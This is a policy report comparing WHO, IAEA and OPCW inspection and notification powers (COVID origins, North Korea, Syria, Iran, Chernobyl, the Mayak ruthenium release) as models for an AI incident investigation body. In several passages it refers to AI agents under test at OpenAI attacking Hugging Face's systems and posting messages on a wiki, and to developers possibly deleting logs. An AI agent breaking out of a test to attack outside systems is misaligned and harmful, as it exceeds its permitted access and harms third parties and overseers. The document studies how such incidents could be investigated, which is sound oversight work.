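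Other governments also have information that outsiders cannot check. In January 2025 the CIA announced that it now judged, with low confidence, that COVID-19 was more likely to have a research-related origin than a natural one, but it did not publish its evidence. SAGO leaned towards a different explanation, and scientists comparing the two could read only SAGO's reasoning.

China confirmed the outbreak two days after the WHO asked, but more than five years later the WHO's scientists still could not say how it began. Some of the evidence may already have been impossible to collect by the time China confirmed the outbreak. The authorities closed and disinfected the Huanan market on 1 January 2020, the day of the WHO's request, and the live animals were gone before anyone could test them thoroughly. But China could still release the patient records and laboratory files, if they survive.

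### A right to inspect?

In May 2021, the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *COVID-19* proposed giving the WHO much stronger powers. The panel had 13 members and was led by two former heads of government, Helen Clark of New Zealand and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf of Liberia. Its members included Zhong Nanshan, the Chinese doctor who had announced in January 2020 that the virus was spreading between people.

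The panel wanted the WHO to have "guaranteed rights of access", as the Associated Press quoted it in The World's *Panel suggests WHO should have more power to stop pandemics* (2021). The WHO would get short-notice access to the relevant sites, samples of the pathogen, and standing visas so that experts could travel without waiting for a new permit. It would also be able to publish information about an outbreak at once, without the government's approval. *How can we stop the next pandemic?*, a news report on the launch, adds that investigators would publish their full findings without delay.

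Devex's *Could a mid-alert system work for health emergencies?* reports that a separate committee reviewing the International Health Regulations suggested that the WHO should share public but unverified information if a state did not respond to a verification request about a significant risk. This more modest proposal would mostly protect the WHO from having to stay silent about something newspapers were already reporting.

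The main argument for a right of access is speed. The international scientists arrived in Wuhan a year after the outbreak. A team that arrived in the first week of January 2020 could have taken its own samples and interviewed patients while they still remembered where they had been. The right would also make a refusal more informative. A government may decline a voluntary offer of help because it thinks it can cope, but it would have to explain why it blocked a visit it had agreed to allow.

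Governments objected that they would be giving up some control over their own territory. They may also have doubted that the right would work when it mattered most. The WHO could not have forced its way into a Chinese laboratory whatever the regulations said, and states sometimes refuse the IAEA's inspectors even though the agency has a legal right to inspect. A government that fears inspections might also test fewer patients so that it has less to report. These are reasons to expect less from a right of access than the panel hoped, but it could still be useful. Most governments answer the WHO's questions, and many of them would probably let inspectors in too.

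Member states did not adopt the panel's proposal. Under the 2024 amendments, a state can still refuse an offer of on-site help. The amendments also create a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", and a committee of states that helps governments carry out the regulations but has no power to punish anyone.

In January 2022 the United States proposed that if a state did not accept the WHO's offer within 48 hours, this should count as a refusal, and the WHO "shall" then immediately share what it knew if the risk justified it. The text that negotiators agreed on in 2024 says "should" instead and sets no deadline. In July 2025 the Trump administration rejected the whole package of amendments, arguing among other things that it threatened American sovereignty. Ten other states also rejected the amendments.

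The United States left the WHO in January 2026. It had rejected the amendments, so while it was a member it remained bound by the earlier version of the regulations. It is less clear whether the regulations still bind it, although they allow non-members to take part.

The pandemic agreement, which the WHO's members adopted in May 2025, does not let the WHO inspect sites or override national laws. It deals mostly with preparing for pandemics and with access to vaccines and medicines. It is not yet in force, and countries cannot sign it until they agree on an annex about sharing samples of dangerous pathogens and the resulting benefits. They had not finished the annex by May 2026 and postponed its adoption to a special session in 2026 or to May 2027, according to WHO's *Seventy-ninth World Health Assembly* (2026).

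### How far the comparison with AI goes

Many people can check a government's answer to the WHO, an advantage that an AI body would often lack. Any well-equipped laboratory with a patient's sample can test for Marburg, and a second laboratory can repeat the test. Other countries can also detect an outbreak that a government denies if someone carries the disease abroad. Thailand found the first known case of the new coronavirus outside China on 13 January 2020, a week before China confirmed that it spread between people.

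In an AI incident, the victim's server log is the nearest equivalent to a patient's sample. Hugging Face could show investigators that somebody had broken in, as a doctor can show that a patient is ill. But the records that explained the attack were at OpenAI, and no other laboratory had a copy.

Delay can also do more harm in an AI investigation. A continuing outbreak produces new patients, so investigators can usually still find the answer after a government stalls for ten days. Many AI incidents are over in days, and routine deletion can remove the records within weeks. An AI body that copied the WHO's 24-hour deadline should therefore also ask, in the same message, that records be preserved. It should not put much weight on a quick denial, because OpenAI did not know about its agents' attack at first, and a government answering on its behalf would have known even less.

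Unofficial sources were essential in both Tanzanian cases, and the WHO has staff in most countries who hear from doctors and officials. An AI body would need similar contacts inside AI companies. The WHO must normally tell the state what it has heard, and can hide its source only with good reason. This rule would be a poor model for an AI body. Hundreds of people in a region may know about unexplained deaths, but perhaps only five employees know about a failed test, so the details of the report might be enough to identify the one who talked.

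Public pressure may work better on some companies than it did on Tanzania in 2019, because a company has customers and investors who can leave. It could also discourage the company from reporting its next incident. The WHO might still hear about an unreported outbreak from a hospital, but an AI body might have no source other than the company.

An AI investigation is more like the search for the origin of COVID-19 than the confirmation of an outbreak. In both, the organisation that may be at fault holds most of the evidence and decides who sees it. But with full access, AI investigators would have better prospects. Nobody can now test the animals that left the Huanan market, whereas a developer that has kept its logs, training records and model weights can let investigators read what the agents did and run the same model again. If the developer refuses, investigators would be in much the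 same position as SAGO, able to say which explanation fits the available evidence but not to rule out the others.

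## What can the IAEA do when a state refuses access or denies an accident?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has the right of access that governments declined to give the WHO, but only for safeguards, the system for checking that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Most countries have a treaty obligation to admit its safeguards inspectors. After a nuclear accident, the agency has to wait for the state concerned to notify it, invite it and agree to what it may see.

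Comparisons with AI often merge the IAEA's roles in weapons inspection and nuclear accidents. An AI agent that escapes from a test is closer to a reactor accident than to a secret bomb programme, and the IAEA's powers over accidents are weak. People who propose an "IAEA for AI" to investigate incidents probably have the weapons inspectors in mind.

### What safeguards inspectors may see

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other member must declare all its nuclear material to the IAEA and accept inspections.

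Inspectors check a nuclear plant's uranium much as an auditor checks a warehouse's stock. If a plant had 500 kg of uranium in January, received 120 kg during the year and shipped 90 kg, it should have 530 kg in December. If inspectors measure only 505 kg, the operator has to explain the missing 25 kg. Measurement error or residue in the pipes may account for part of the gap, but a loss much larger than the uncertainty of the instruments suggests theft or diversion. Inspectors use seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits, so they do not have to remeasure everything each time.

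This works well for material that a state has declared. But Iraq ran a secret weapons programme alongside the facilities the IAEA was inspecting, and inspectors uncovered it only in 1991, after the Gulf War. The agency's 35-country Board of Governors then confirmed that inspectors could also look for undeclared material. The existing agreements gave them few tools for this, as the former IAEA lawyer Laura Rockwood explains in the Arms Control Association's *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*. In 1997 the Board therefore approved the Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplement that makes wider access routine. More than 140 countries now have one in force.

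| Kind of access | Purpose | Where inspectors may go | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine inspection | Check declared material against the state's records | Agreed points in declared facilities | 24 hours for plants handling plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, usually a week elsewhere; some visits are unannounced |
| Special inspection | Fill a gap when the IAEA finds the state's information inadequate | Potentially any relevant place, declared or not | No fixed period, because the IAEA must consult the state first |
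| Access under the Additional Protocol | Look for undeclared activity or resolve an inconsistency | Anywhere on a nuclear site, certain related places such as uranium mines, and other places for environmental samples | 24 hours, or two hours on a site that inspectors are already visiting |

A state can ask for managed access under the Additional Protocol, for instance to cover commercially sensitive equipment, as long as inspectors can still answer their question.

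Requesting a special inspection is much more confrontational. The state can dispute the need for one, but if the Board decides that access is "essential and urgent", it can demand access before the dispute ends. If the state still refuses, inspectors cannot force their way in, but the Board can find the state in non-compliance, cut off technical help and report it to the UN Security Council.

Even full access cannot prove that a state has no secret programme. The IAEA told the Security Council in 2003 that this was true of Iraq, where its inspectors had unusually strong powers. They had found no signs of a revived nuclear weapons programme, and the agency could conclude with high confidence that there wasn't one. The agency was right, as Rockwood notes, but the United States and its allies still invaded.

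### Romania and North Korea

By 2011 the IAEA had used special inspections only twice, according to Crail's *IAEA Sends Syria Nuclear Case to UN*. States have been just as reluctant to use challenge inspections, the equivalent power in the chemical weapons treaty.

Romania asked the IAEA to carry out a special inspection in Romania itself. The government that replaced Nicolae Ceaușescu's dictatorship in 1989 told the agency that the old regime had secretly separated a small amount of plutonium. Romania made the request in May 1992 and the agency's director general reported the results in September, according to the Belfer Center's *The Case for an Immediate IAEA Special Inspection in Syria*. In June the Board had asked for a report to the Security Council "for information purposes", so Romania faced no penalty. The new government wanted to build confidence and could blame the old regime for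 the plutonium.

In May 1992 North Korea gave the IAEA its first declaration, which said that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in 1990. Inspectors took samples from the separation plant and its waste. Chemical separation removes americium from plutonium, but one form of plutonium slowly decays into more americium, so the amount in a sample shows roughly when the separation took place. The samples pointed to several separations over a number of years, and the waste did not match the declared plutonium, so North Korea had probably made plutonium that it had not declared.

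American satellite images showed two sites in North Korea that seemed to hold nuclear waste. The waste might have revealed how much plutonium the country had produced, but North Korea refused to let IAEA inspectors see the sites.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 1993 | The director general requests a special inspection. North Korea refuses. |
| 12 March 1993 | North Korea announces that it will leave the NPT. It suspends the decision in June. |
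| 1 April 1993 | The Board finds North Korea in non-compliance and refers it to the Security Council. |
| 11 May 1993 | The Council calls on North Korea to comply. |
| May 1994 | North Korea hastily unloads the fuel from its reactor, which prevents inspectors from establishing the fuel's history. |
| June 1994 | The Board suspends technical help other than medical projects. North Korea leaves the IAEA. |
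| October 1994 | North Korea agrees with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme in return for two power reactors. The IAEA monitors the freeze. |
| December 2002 | North Korea cuts the seals, disables the cameras and orders the inspectors to leave. |

The samples showed that the declaration was wrong but could not establish how much plutonium North Korea had. Examining the reactor fuel might have let inspectors confirm whether it was the reactor's first load and estimate how much plutonium any earlier fuel could have produced. North Korea destroyed this evidence more than a year after the request, while diplomats were still discussing access. The IAEA never got a complete picture, and North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

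### Should the IAEA have demanded access in Syria?

In September 2007 Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour in eastern Syria. The United States told the IAEA in April 2008 that the building had been a secret reactor. By then Syria had cleared the site and built over it. Syria let inspectors visit the site once, in June 2008, and they found uranium particles of a type not in Syria's declared inventory. Syria refused their request to visit three other sites.

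Acton, Fitzpatrick and Goldschmidt warned in *The IAEA Should Call for a Special Inspection in Syria* (2009) that the agency's special inspection power would weaken if it went unused in such a clear case, because future suspects would cite Syria as a precedent. They also objected to the director general's remark that countries are innocent until proven guilty. They argued that a state, unlike a suspect in a police investigation, can keep its guilt from being proven by shutting investigators out.

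Acton and colleagues also suggested that if Syria refused, the Board could report it to the Security Council for information only. Council members could promise not to impose sanctions if Syria then cooperated fully, even if the building turned out to have been a reactor. This would have given Syria a reason to confess, in addition to its fear of what might happen if it stayed silent.

Olli Heinonen, who led the agency's investigation in Syria until August 2010, called for a special inspection in his article for the Belfer Center. The Board had said in 1992 that the agency should use such inspections only rarely. Heinonen argued that they would be rare anyway, because most states cooperate, and that the agency should not hesitate to use them when a state does not. Libya and South Korea had also broken their reporting duties, but gave inspectors all the access they requested, so a special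 inspection was unnecessary.

Simpson (2008) argued for caution in *IAEA special inspections after Israel's raid on Syria*. She wrote that a refused request would damage the IAEA's credibility more than never making one. She also argued that the agency would look foolish if it demanded access and found nothing, and that many Board members disliked relying on other countries' intelligence. Simpson was writing before the American briefing and the discovery of the particles, when the public evidence was mostly press reports and disputed satellite photographs. Her advice was sensible then but much less persuasive by 2009.

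Yukiya Amano, who became director general in December 2009, never requested the inspection. He instead compared the American intelligence with publicly available evidence and reported in May 2011 that the building was "very likely" a reactor. According to *The IAEA and Syria* (Hibbs, 2011), the agency's experts were virtually certain, but cautious lawyers added the qualification. On 9 June the Board voted 17 to 6 to find Syria in non-compliance and refer it to the Security Council. Eleven states abstained, and diplomats from some of them said that "very likely" was too weak a basis for a referral. China and Russia voted against, and the Council took no action.

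Requesting a special inspection would probably have helped even if Syria had refused. Bruno Pellaud, a former IAEA head of safeguards, told Crail that a refusal would have given the referral "much more substance". The Board could then have based its finding on a refusal that everyone could see, without asking its members to trust American intelligence.

### What inspectors found in Syria after Assad

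Rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. His successor, Ahmad al-Sharaa, granted the IAEA unrestricted access in June 2025, according to the Arms Control Association (2025). Samples the agency had collected in 2024 at one of three locations connected with Dair Alzour contained many particles of processed uranium. Some of the particles were consistent with an early step in turning uranium ore into fuel.

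On 17 July 2026 Syria informed the IAEA of nuclear material at another undeclared site. *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says* (Liechtenstein, 2026) reports that inspectors who visited in August had to tear down walls to reach it. They found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, including 55 tonnes in fuel rods, according to Al-Monitor (2026). At Dair Alzour, Syrian and IAEA experts began removing reactor remnants from under reinforced concrete, according to the Syrian foreign minister's account in *Syria says IAEA decision closes 15-year safeguards file* (Fares, 2026). Inspectors also confirmed the existence of a plant that had made the fuel. On 9 September the Board agreed by consensus that Syria was no longer in non-compliance, according to *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities* (Murphy, 2026).

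The agency was right about the reactor in 2011, three years after its inspectors last saw the site. Satellite images had shown the shape of a large building. But the agency located the 73 tonnes of uranium only after the government decided to talk, because the fuel was behind a wall and only someone with inside knowledge could point to it.

The IAEA was able to establish what Syria had built, but its investigation left other questions open, including who else was responsible. The Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs statement *IAEA Board of Governors* noted that some sample results were still pending. The agency had said in 2011 that its information pointed to North Korean help with the reactor. AFP (2026) reported that in September 2026 the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, said nobody had assigned him to investigate that connection further.

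### Iran, 2025 and 2026

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance, after a long investigation into uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities the next day (Geo News, *IAEA escalates Iran nuclear dispute with first Security Council referral*, 2026), and the United States later joined the attacks. All inspections stopped. By the end of the month, Iran had suspended cooperation with the IAEA under a new law.

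Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on 9 September 2025 on how inspections could resume. By November inspectors had returned to many of the facilities the attacks had not damaged, according to an IAEA statement to the Board (2025). But Iran kept them out of the bombed sites, and it renounced the Cairo agreement that month after the Board passed a resolution demanding information. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026.

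Before the first attacks, Iran had about 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. It contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, the form used in bombs. The IAEA treats 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one weapon, so the stockpile would be enough for about ten if Iran enriched it further. Inspectors should check such material every month, but by November 2026 they had not been able to check it for almost a year and a half, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). They also did not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan, which they had been due to visit on the day the 2025 attacks began.

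Iran says it cannot hold talks on monitoring under the threat of further attack. It told the IAEA it was worried about the confidentiality of inspection data, and complained that the United States was offering up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme. Press TV's *Routine nuclear inspections 'impossible' amid aggression* (2026) gives Iran's argument that normal inspections are "materially impracticable" in these circumstances.

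This objection has some force, because details about where Iran keeps its uranium would be valuable to the countries that have bombed it, and the IAEA cannot protect a site that it has inspected. However, the agency sees no technical reason why inspectors could not return, and it has proposed gradual steps. Britain, France, Germany and the United States insist that safeguards obligations continue in all circumstances (UK government, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, 2026). Iran also has an interest in keeping its opponents unsure how much of the uranium survived.

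On 9 September 2026, the day it closed the Syrian case, the Board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. The resolution passed by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). Iran called it "fundamentally irrelevant". Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that at the next Board meeting, in November, Grossi said the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant.

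### What refusal cost

| State | What it withheld | Formal response | Other consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, from 1993 | Two suspected waste sites and the history of its reactor fuel | Referral and loss of most technical help | A promise of two reactors, never completed, and deliveries of fuel oil; broad UN sanctions followed the 2006 test |
| Syria, from 2008 | Three other sites, documents and further visits to Dair Alzour | Referral, but no action by the Security Council | Few that resulted clearly from the refusal |
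| Iran, from 2025 | The bombed sites and the enriched uranium | Referral in September 2026 | The return of UN sanctions in September 2025, partly over access |

The IAEA's own penalties were light. A referral to the Security Council has serious consequences only if the Council acts on it, and any of the five permanent members, which are also the NPT's five nuclear-weapon states, can veto action.

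The larger consequences came from governments acting outside the agency. In 2025 Britain, France and Germany offered to delay the return of UN sanctions on Iran if it restored inspectors' access, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks with the United States. Iran did not meet these conditions, and the sanctions returned. The military attacks are harder to attribute to a refusal, because Israel must have prepared its attack well before the Board's vote, and inspectors were still working in Iran when the attack began.

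Romania and Syria disclosed their secrets after changes of government. A new government can blame the old one, and may care more about foreign aid and trade than about protecting its predecessor. New owners or managers could have a similar effect at a company. But Syria's case remained open for 15 years after the Board's finding, and few AI records would last that long unless someone deliberately preserved them.

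### What a state must report after an accident

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not tell other countries. On 28 April workers at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear power plant, set off radiation alarms, and technicians soon realised the contamination came from outside the plant. When Swedish diplomats asked, Soviet officials at first said they knew of no accident. Moscow issued a short public statement that evening.

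Five months later governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. A state must "forthwith" notify the countries that may be affected, directly or through the IAEA, if an accident releases radioactive material that may cross a border and be of "radiological safety significance" to another country. It must give the time, exact location and nature of the accident, and then promptly send further information, such as the probable cause and the amount released.

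The convention sets no deadline in hours, unlike the WHO's 24-hour rule. The state that had the accident first judges whether the release is significant enough to report. Other governments can ask it for more information, which it must provide promptly "as far as is reasonably practicable". The IAEA passes the information on and can offer help, but it has no right to inspect the site or take samples there.

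Radiation monitors in other countries partly make up for this. When fighting resumed in Iran in 2026, the agency's emergency centre collected readings from a regional network, and on 2 March the IAEA (2026) reported no rise above normal background levels. The readings were useful evidence against a large release while inspectors could not visit the bombed sites, but they could not be used to locate the enriched uranium.

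### Two explanations of Chernobyl

In August 1986, Soviet scientists led by Valery Legasov presented their account of the Chernobyl accident at an IAEA meeting in Vienna. They were unusually open about the sequence of events, and many foreign experts were impressed. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), a panel that advises the IAEA's director general, published its report, INSAG-1, soon afterwards. The panel had not investigated the accident itself and relied on what the Soviet scientists had presented.

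INSAG-1 put most of the blame on the operators. They had been testing whether the turbine could briefly power the pumps during a blackout. According to the report, they broke a series of rules, switched off safety systems and brought the reactor into an unstable state. The report also discussed weaknesses in the design, but mainly as something that made the operators' errors worse.

In 1992 the same panel published a revision, INSAG-7, which gave much more weight to the reactor. It drew on new Soviet reports, including one from a commission that had re-examined the accident in 1991. Two flaws were especially important:

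- In this type of reactor, water absorbs some of the neutrons that sustain the nuclear reaction. As the water boiled into steam, it absorbed fewer, so the reaction could speed up and boil more water.
- The control rods had graphite sections below the part that absorbs neutrons. When the operators pressed the emergency shutdown button, the graphite first pushed water out of the lower part of the reactor. This briefly increased the reaction there, at a moment when the reactor was already close to running out of control.

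Soviet specialists had seen the control-rod effect in tests in 1983, but the designers had not corrected it, and the operators did not properly understand the danger. INSAG-7 also found that some of the supposed violations broke no rule. For example, INSAG-1 had said that regulations forbade running the reactor below 700 megawatts of thermal power, but there was no such rule. The panel still criticised the operators for going ahead with a badly planned test and leaving too few control rods in the reactor, but it also criticised the designers, the regulators and the Soviet nuclear industry's general attitude to safety.

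The first explanation suited the Soviet government because other reactors of the same design were still running, and dismissing operators was easier than rebuilding those reactors. Legasov's team gave foreigners a detailed account that was accurate in many respects, which probably made the omissions harder to notice. An outside panel could check the account against physics, but without the plant's design history and operating rules, it could not tell that the designers had known about the flaw in the control rods or that some of the cited rules did not exist.

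Similarly, METR corrected OpenAI's first explanation of the Hugging Face attack once it could read the transcripts. The first explanation of the Chernobyl accident took six years to correct, and the correction came largely from inside the Soviet Union as political controls loosened.

### A cloud that no state explained

At the start of October 2017, monitoring stations in several European countries detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal produced by nuclear fission, in the air. The amounts reaching most of Europe were far too small to harm anyone, but they could not have come from a natural source. The IAEA asked governments for their measurements and asked whether they knew of an event that could explain them. Dozens sent data, but none reported a release.

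Scientists could rule out a reactor accident because it would also have released iodine, caesium and other radioactive elements, and the stations found almost nothing except ruthenium. A falling satellite with a ruthenium power source could also have produced the cloud, but the IAEA found no record of one coming down at that time. The most likely source was a plant that processes used nuclear fuel, where a chemical step can turn ruthenium into a gas and separate it from the other elements.

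To find the likely region, researchers took a possible release site and time, used wind records to calculate where the cloud would have gone, and compared the result with the measurements. They repeated this for other sites and times. In November 2017 France's nuclear safety institute, IRSN, concluded that the release had most likely happened between the Volga river and the Ural mountains in the last week of September.

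Later that month Russia's weather service published high readings from the southern Urals. At Argayash, a village about 30 km from the Mayak nuclear complex, the level was 986 times that of the previous month. Mayak and its owner, the state company Rosatom, denied any release.

In 2019 Olivier Masson and colleagues published an analysis of more than 1,300 measurements from 29 countries. They estimated a release of about 250 trillion becquerels (radioactive decays per second) and identified Mayak as the probable source. The stations also detected a second form of the metal, ruthenium-103. Half of it decays in about 39 days, so the ratio of ruthenium-103 to ruthenium-106 falls roughly 300-fold each year after fuel leaves a reactor. There was enough ruthenium-103 to show that the fuel had been out of the reactor for about two years or less, although plants usually wait longer before processing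 it. Mayak had a contract to make a powerful radioactive source for a physics experiment in Italy, which could have required such fresh fuel.

This is strong evidence about the region and the type of activity, and good circumstantial evidence about the plant. But the scientists could not determine from outside which piece of equipment had failed, whether anyone had made a mistake, or how much radiation the workers had received. A Russian institute set up an international scientific commission, which met in 2018 without agreeing on the source, and Russia never accepted responsibility.

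The IAEA could not have settled the matter with its safeguards powers. Russia is one of the five nuclear-weapon states, so it has no comprehensive safeguards agreement of the kind that allows special inspections in other countries. It is also unclear whether the Early Notification Convention required a report, since Russia could have argued that such a thin cloud posed no danger to other states.

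### Which features carry over to AI?

Nuclear inspectors can rely on physical evidence that is hard to create or remove. An inventory check can reveal that someone has taken 25 kg of uranium from a store, but it can't reveal that someone has copied a model's weights, because the developer still has the original. Uranium particles can also remain after a state demolishes a building, but inspectors may have nothing left to examine after a company deletes a log and its backups.

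Some features of AI can still play a similar role.

| Nuclear evidence | Nearest AI equivalent | How far it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Counted uranium and plutonium | Counted AI chips | Shows who could train or run large models, but reveals little about what the models did |
| Particles left at a site | Logs held by victims, cloud providers and network operators | Covers only events that reached their systems, and only until they delete the logs |
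| Americium that dates plutonium | Separate logs that should agree, and tests of a transcript against the model | Can expose a false record if investigators have access to both sides |
| Seals and cameras | Hashes of logs that the developer lodges every hour | Reveals later changes, but not events that the software never recorded |
| A radioactive cloud | Attack traffic on many networks, or agents' messages on public websites | May reveal that something happened without showing who ran the agents |

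Chips are AI's closest equivalent to nuclear material. A few companies make the most advanced ones, and large data centres use so much electricity that they are difficult to hide. A chip inventory could help check whether a country was secretly training very large models. It would be much less helpful after an incident, because one server with eight high-memory chips can hold the weights of a trillion-parameter model. An inspector could count 100,000 chips to within ten and still miss that server. Incidents can also happen on declared chips, as one did on OpenAI's in July.

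The ruthenium case is the more encouraging comparison, because scientists in many countries pooled small pieces of evidence and reached a useful conclusion without the suspected state's help. Companies that suffer similar attacks could also pool their logs. Attacks are harder to trace than a plume carried by the wind, though, because an attacker can send traffic through hacked computers in other countries. An agent can also give a false name. The messages on the German wiki in which agents identified themselves as OpenAI's were a good lead, but anyone could have typed them.

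A right to inspect at 24 hours' notice would be much less useful for AI than for nuclear plants, unless the developer had already lodged hashes of its logs and another company held copies. A state would struggle to dismantle a nuclear plant and remove all traces of it within a day, but an employee could delete a set of logs in a few minutes.

An AI body would also need something to compare its findings with. North Korea's declaration gave inspectors a specific claim to test, and the samples contradicted it. A developer could similarly declare in advance which models it was testing, in which environments and with what internet access. If a victim's logs then pointed to a model or server missing from the declaration, investigators would have a discrepancy to pursue even if they did not yet know the cause of the incident.

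The Additional Protocol is a better model for an AI incident body than the special inspection. Requesting a special inspection amounts to accusing the state, so the IAEA has hesitated to request one even when it had strong evidence. Inspectors ask for access under the protocol more than a hundred times in a typical year, and a request does not imply that the state has done anything wrong. The evaluators who now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI have made outside visits somewhat more ordinary, though both companies let them in voluntarily.

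Under the NPT, the five nuclear-weapon states accept only the inspections they choose, which is why no inspector could demand to see Mayak. The most advanced AI developers are in the United States and China. If an AI treaty gave these two countries a similar exemption, inspectors would have firm rights mainly in countries where the most capable models are not trained.

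## What have fact-finding missions on chemical weapons and air crashes achieved?

Fact-finding missions have confirmed chemical attacks in places that inspectors could not safely enter, and investigators from rival countries routinely examine the flight recorders of crashed aircraft together. Both kinds of investigation have mostly had the consent of the governments concerned. States have the right to demand a chemical weapons inspection that the inspected state may not refuse, but none had used it by July 2025.

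### Ten days to answer

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons in 193 countries. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects chemical plants and checks that states destroy their stockpiles.

A member state that suspects another of cheating can ask it for clarification. Under the treaty text in US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article IX*, the other state must reply within 10 days with "information sufficient to answer the doubt or concern". The WHO's deadline is 24 hours, but an acknowledgement is enough to meet it.

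The accuser can also send its questions through the OPCW's Executive Council, which has 41 member states. If the reply seems inadequate, the Council can ask again and have experts examine the available information. If still dissatisfied, the accuser can request a special session of the Council or, after 60 days, of all member states, which may recommend measures.

In August 2020 someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent. On 5 October 2021, Britain and 44 other states put questions to Russia about the poisoning. Russia was already accusing the West of politicising the OPCW (Meier and Kelle, 2021). It replied two days later, but according to the German Federal Foreign Office the reply did not answer the questions, and the 45 states repeated them in November. Russia had meanwhile put its own questions to Britain, Germany, France and Sweden, and on 2 November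 it circulated an assessment of their answers (Russian Federation, 2021).

Navalny died in a Russian prison in February 2024. Two years later, Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden concluded from samples of his remains that he had been given epibatidine, a toxin found in some South American frogs. They sent Russia questions through the Council on 5 March 2026. Russia replied on 13 March, within the deadline, as OPCW's *Circulation of the Response by the Russian Federation* (2026) records. France sent a further letter in May, which the Council's chair distributed in OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026).

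In July Russia's representative, Vladimir Tarabrin, told the Council that Russia always answers questions on time and in the style in which they are asked. He complained that Russia's accusers demand an admission of guilt and offer no evidence, according to the Russian state news agency РИА Новости's *Постпред при ОЗХО опроверг утверждения о неготовности России сотрудничать* (2026).

Anyone can check whether Russia met the deadline, but whether its answer was sufficient is a matter of judgment, and most of the governments judging it are parties to the dispute. An AI body would need someone neutral to assess the replies it receives.

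### The inspection that nobody requests

Any member state can also demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member state, including undeclared sites, and the inspected state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's director-general must notify that state at least 12 hours before the team arrives in the country.

The Executive Council can stop an inspection within 12 hours of receiving the request if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope. This requires the votes of three-quarters of all its members, or 31 of 41, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part. If inspections instead needed the Council's approval, the accused could gain time by lobbying its members.

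The host can still negotiate over the perimeter and keep inspectors off the site for up to 108 hours after they land, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*. In the meantime, inspectors can film the exits and search departing vehicles other than private cars. Watching the exits is a reasonable way to guard a stock of nerve agent, which has to leave through a gate, but it would not protect logs, which can be deleted on site.

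Once inside, the team works under managed access, which lets the host protect secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. For example, the host may:

- remove sensitive papers and cover equipment
- log off its computers
- limit the analysis of samples to whether they contain chemicals listed in the treaty
- have inspectors choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them.

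A host that withholds full access must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is complying. The inspectors' final report must also assess how much access and cooperation they received, so other states can judge how far to trust the findings.

An AI treaty could not copy this list unchanged, because investigators would lose the evidence they had come for if a developer could log off its computers. Random selection would be more useful, since investigators could choose the dates or agents whose logs they read in full. Limited chemical analysis resembles the comparison programs described earlier, which reveal only the number of matching records.

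According to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), no state had requested a challenge inspection or an "investigation of alleged use", a related procedure for reported attacks, since the convention took effect. The OPCW still trains for both, but many governments have neglected the preparations. By 31 May 2025, 51 states had not designated a point of entry for inspectors and 107 had not said which radio frequencies the teams could use.

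Requesting a challenge inspection is risky for the accuser. *The CWC challenge inspection scheme* points out that a request implies suspicion and that, as with an IAEA special inspection, the inspectors may find nothing. The accuser also has to explain its suspicion, which may expose an intelligence source, and the accused might respond with its own request. In the convention's early years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating it but never requested an inspection. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) calls such a request a venture into "uncharted territory".

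The possibility of an inspection may have deterred some states from cheating, but nobody can measure that. The power to inspect depends on a government willing to use it, because the OPCW's staff cannot start an investigation themselves, as the director-general reminded members in OPCW (2025). For example, there are serious allegations of chemical attacks in Sudan, but the director-general said in March 2026 that no state had sent a sufficiently substantiated request for further action there (OPCW, *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council*, 2026).

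Governments have preferred to invite the OPCW to their own territory. After someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England, in March 2018, an OPCW team collected blood samples independently and confirmed Britain's identification of the nerve agent, but did not name a culprit. After each of three visits to Ukraine, the OPCW confirmed that samples from the battlefield contained CS, a riot-control agent that the convention forbids in warfare. Similarly, a company that has been hacked could invite an international AI incident body to examine its servers without the consent of the developer whose AI agent may be responsible.

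### How the treaty reaches a private plant

The Chemical Weapons Convention binds states, so governments need national laws to get inspectors into private plants. In the United States, any facility can face a challenge inspection, whether or not it has declared any chemicals, according to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which escorts the inspectors.

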